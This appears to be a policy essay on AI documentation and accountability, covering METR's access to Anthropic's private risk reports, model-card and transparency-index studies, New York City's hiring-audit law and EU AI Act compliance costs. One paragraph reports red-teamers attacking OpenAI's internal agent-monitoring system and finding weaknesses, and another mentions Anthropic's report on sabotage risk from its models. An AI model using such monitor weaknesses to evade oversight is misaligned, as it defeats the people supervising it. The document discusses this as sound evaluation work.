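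Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can add by reading the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close the estimate was to two.

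Companies also have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing the details before OpenAI could fix them would have made the monitor easier to evade, so a delay is reasonable in such a case.

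An outsider can check whether a company is using secrecy to hide bad news. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw both the full and redacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. That judgement is useful only to readers who trust METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from the work, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access.

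METR is more financially independent than most financial auditors, whose clients pay them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. The bigger threat to METR's independence is that it could lose access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. An evaluator who fears losing access may soften a criticism without being asked. Expertise matters too, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also wants tests that others can repeat.

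Companies can let evaluators see confidential evidence and still protect it. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms where auditors can read the most sensitive material but can't copy it, with a log of everything they open. Most of the remaining conflict is over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's terms for METR handle this fairly well, because they fix the categories of redaction in advance and let METR tell the public when it disagrees with a redaction. Similarly, if a company can delay a report until it has fixed a weakness, the agreement should set a final date and let the evaluators say that the report exists and who is delaying it.

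## Does keeping records improve control, and at what cost?

METR can tell readers whether Anthropic has removed something important from a report, but even a complete report may not change what the company does. Records help only if people write them, get them right and act on them. Researchers know most about whether records exist, because that is the easiest to measure. A program can count thousands of model cards in an afternoon, but checking whether a card is accurate requires testing the model, and learning whether it prevented any harm requires comparing people who used it with people who had no card.

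### How much companies write down

*What's documented in AI?*, by Liang and colleagues, is the largest count of model cards, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its data date from 1 October 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 43 per cent of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

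| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The researchers found performance figures in only 26.9 per cent of evaluation sections, which is about 4 per cent of all cards, though some cards may have given results elsewhere. Software had generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact from a standard template. Filling in a section this way takes little effort, so counting completed sections is a poor way to judge how much thought went into them.

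More recent counts cover fewer systems in more depth. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition has new indicators, for example on how companies acquire data, and includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six companies themselves. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. At least one decline doesn't depend on the scoring, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

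*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gaps in safety information. The researchers looked for eight kinds of it on each of 30 prominent AI agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An agent's tools and permissions can make a harmless model dangerous, so a report on the model alone leaves out much of the risk. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

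Both indexes measure what companies publish, so a company with a score of 14 may still keep excellent internal records. The published information may also contain mistakes, even for a company with a score of 95.

### What buyers get when they ask

Published documents might be thin because nobody in particular asked for them. American public bodies in the GovAI Coalition, by contrast, ask companies that want to sell them AI to fill in a form with 23 open questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them.

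Companies described the intended use of their products well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark for it. But 21 forms gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. One company reported 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". A city can't use that figure without knowing what the company tested and what counted as a correct answer.

The interviews help explain this. Some sellers treated the form as advertising, because the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable list. Others feared that competitors would use public records laws to read about their methods. Many had built their product on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Better questions would solve only some of these problems. Kuehnert and colleagues advise cities to use the form to start a conversation and then run their own tests. Some sellers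 did share more once they trusted the buyer.

The reviewers judged whether the answers contained enough evidence to interpret the companies' claims. They didn't test the products, so the study measured how complete the answers were, not whether they were true. A form with a precise but false accuracy figure could have scored higher than one in which the company admitted it didn't yet know the figure.

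### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

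For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other jobs.

Reports are missing for 95 per cent of these employers, but nobody can tell how many of them broke the law. The law covers an employer only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgement, and the employer decides whether this applies. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the missing reports "null compliance", because each may mean a violation, an exemption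 or no AI at all. The city could have avoided much of the problem by requiring employers to file a short statement listing the tools they use and explaining why they consider any of them exempt.

The published reports also probably show better results than audits overall. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reasons are unknown, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

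The city did little to find missing or faulty reports. New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state's auditors identified at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of those about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the comptroller's newsletter, adds that the department struggled most when employers had disclosed nothing. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors also found that the department's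 own documentation was incomplete.

The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It may also become stricter in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget and more staff.

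The city has a similar problem with its own AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city has been criticized for relying on agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that this year's list documented a record number of tools. That is progress in record-keeping, but nobody can tell from the list whether an agency left out a tool.

None of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need selection rates from before and after July 2023, preferably for the same employers in New York and in a city without such a law. If the gap between groups narrowed only in New York, the law would be a plausible cause. The survey did find one company that had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. Whether applicants gained from this depends on how fairly its recruiters choose without the software.

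### Do records change decisions or reduce harm?

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding documentation changes how often models are downloaded. They wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the change in weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after with the change for 92 similar models that they left alone. This comparison accounts for anything that affected downloads of all the models, such as a holiday.

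For 16 of the models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 48 per cent. For the other 26, which got their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, about the same as for the comparison group. The researchers suspect that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the larger batch. It could also be that the effect is small and the 29 per cent was partly luck.

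Downloads are a poor measure of control. If a model card warns that a model fails on medical text, a hospital that reads it may decide not to download the model. The card would have worked, but the study would count the lost download as a failure. Karen Boyd's experiment with datasheets used a more relevant measure, whether engineers noticed ethical problems, though it did not test whether they prevented any harm.

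Stronger evidence that changing how people produce records can reduce harm comes from outside AI. Factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire their own auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

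The experiment assigned factories to the new system at random, so the result is hard to explain by cleaner factories choosing honest auditors. But it compared two ways of auditing, so it doesn't show what an audit achieves compared with no audit. Pollution is also easier to measure than the harm from a hiring tool.

The evidence on change control is less encouraging. For *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed thousands of people who work in software. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. These are correlations in self-reported data, and companies with fragile systems may require more approvals. Still, the results suggest that approval from someone far from the work adds little. This supports the insurer's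 rule of sending a change to a manager only if it would reroute many claims or alter an input, and showing the manager the test results.

A single organisation can rarely measure the effect of its records by counting incidents. Suppose the insurer averages three incidents a year and has only one in the year after it improves its change records. Even if the better records had no effect, it would have one or none in about 20 per cent of years. A more practical test is to plant 20 known faults in a copy of the claims platform and ask analysts to find the causes, giving them the change records for ten faults chosen at random. If they diagnose those ten much faster than the others, that would be good evidence that the records help analysts diagnose faults, but not that they prevent them.

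### Documentation as a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself. The organisation then puts its effort into whatever auditors can check. In an earlier paper, quoted by Verma and colleagues, he calls auditing "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, keeping more records may not make a company safer, and may make it less safe if the records reassure people who would otherwise have checked the work themselves.

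The insurer's first weekly check fits this description. It couldn't detect the fault in water-damage claims, but it would have satisfied an auditor who counted the analyst's signatures.

Hospitals have tested a similar practice, the surgical safety checklist. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced one. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that the death rate at 101 of them went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected either result. A common explanation for the differing results is that the eight hospitals trained their teams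 and adapted the checklist, while some staff in Ontario may only have ticked the boxes.

Power's criticism therefore justifies changing what auditors check, but not ending record-keeping. An auditor can test the work itself by rerunning a claim or planting a fault, but only if the insurer has kept the inputs and settings. The insurer should drop any form that staff fill in by hand if it hasn't changed a decision in the past year and nobody would need it to investigate an incident. Automatic logs need a different test, because they take little staff time and may be useful only once in several years.

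### What the work costs and who can afford it

Record-keeping takes time, and a small company may have only five engineers. Raposo argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Companies' arguments about the Act's cost are often based on a few figures from 2021. In its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and a company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

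These figures derive from a study that Andrea Renda and colleagues carried out for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021). Renda's team estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the time by a standard wage. For a company that did none of the work already, meeting the main requirements would cost €29,277 per system, or 17 per cent of the system's assumed value. Documentation and record-keeping made up €4,390 of this. The Commission's figure is lower partly because it counts human oversight as a cost to users, and partly because it expects companies to do some of the work anyway.

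The same study estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the upper figures to warn in 2021 that a small business could face costs of €400,000. It also put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Some of the study's researchers replied that many companies already have a quality system. They also said the think tank had applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI, when the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk.

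All these figures are forecasts that researchers made before the EU had agreed the final text and before most companies were building products on large language models. The researchers also had to assume a typical system, although a CV filter and a surgical robot need very different amounts of testing.

The forecasts support the complaint that costs fall harder on small firms, because a quality system costs about the same however many products it covers. At €193,000, it adds €96,500 per system for a company that sells two and €3,860 for a company that sells 50. Simplified forms reduce the writing but not the cost of setting up procedures. Small firms could share an auditor or a standard set of procedures, and regulators could provide free templates and logging software. A blanket exemption would be harder to justify, because a biased tool does the same harm to the applicants it rejects when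 its maker is small.

Estimates of the cost of record-keeping can also omit the largest expense, which is often the measurement behind the record. The insurer planned to have two handlers label each of 400 claims a week. At six minutes per label, that takes 80 hours a week. At €30 an hour, two weeks of labelling cost €4,800, more than the study's whole estimate for documentation and record-keeping. Writing the result in the log takes a minute. An insurer that wants to save money should therefore review its sample sizes before it shortens its change records.

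### When candour becomes evidence

A company that records its faults honestly may create evidence that can be used against it in court. If an employer in New York City publishes an impact ratio of 0.7, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it in a discrimination claim. The city's maximum fine for noncompliance is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a large lawsuit can cost far more, so the employer's own lawyer might advise it not to publish, or not to test at all. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal rule protected employers that published their audits. The risk of federal enforcement has since shrunk, because President Trump told agencies in 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

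Some companies may try to keep their audit findings confidential. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which usually keeps a lawyer's advice out of court. A privileged review can help an employer find and fix a problem, but if it becomes the normal way to test for bias, applicants and researchers will learn even less than they do now.

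Avoiding records carries legal risks too. An employer without test results can't show that it took care, and emails and former employees may still reveal what it knew. American federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so fixing a fault is less risky than it may seem. That rule may not cover the investigation that led to the repair.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by protecting those who report mistakes without excusing the harm. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator then normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports and fixes a biased tool, while leaving applicants free to claim compensation. Full immunity would go too far because it would take evidence away from the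 people the tool had harmed.

Companies can also word their records more carefully without hiding anything. An analyst can give an investigator the facts by writing "The model sent 105 telephone claims to review because of a currency error", without adding "We were negligent", a legal conclusion that the analyst isn't qualified to reach.

### Gaming the published figure

Once a published number affects a company's reputation, staff have a reason to improve the number instead of the system, much as they may adjust an internal threshold to avoid alerts. The New York law gives them considerable freedom to do this. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it lets an audit exclude historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the report discloses the exclusion. It also lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

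Suppose a tool passes 100 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men between January and June, and 130 of 500 women and 145 of 500 men between July and December. The impact ratio for the whole year is 0.78. If the audit leaves out the first half, the ratio becomes 0.90. The employer may have a good reason, such as a new version of the tool in July, or may prefer the higher figure. A reader can tell which only if the report gives both ratios and the date of the change.

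Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. Employers omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. The rule is statistically sensible, but a tool could disadvantage these applicants for years without any published figure showing it. Combining several years of data would give a more reliable ratio for small groups.

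Transparency rankings can also encourage companies to prepare answers that only look good. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored higher, and that five of the largest developers all ranked in the middle. They suspect these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Changing the indicators makes such answers harder to prepare but also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. The index could keep a fixed core of indicators for comparison and change the rest.

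Gaming is a reason to publish figures that others can check. If New York required the number of applicants and selections for each group and month, readers could recalculate the ratio for any period they chose. For very small groups, the city could collect the numbers privately to protect applicants' identities. It could also follow Gujarat's example by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a fund employers contribute to, and repeating a few audits each year.
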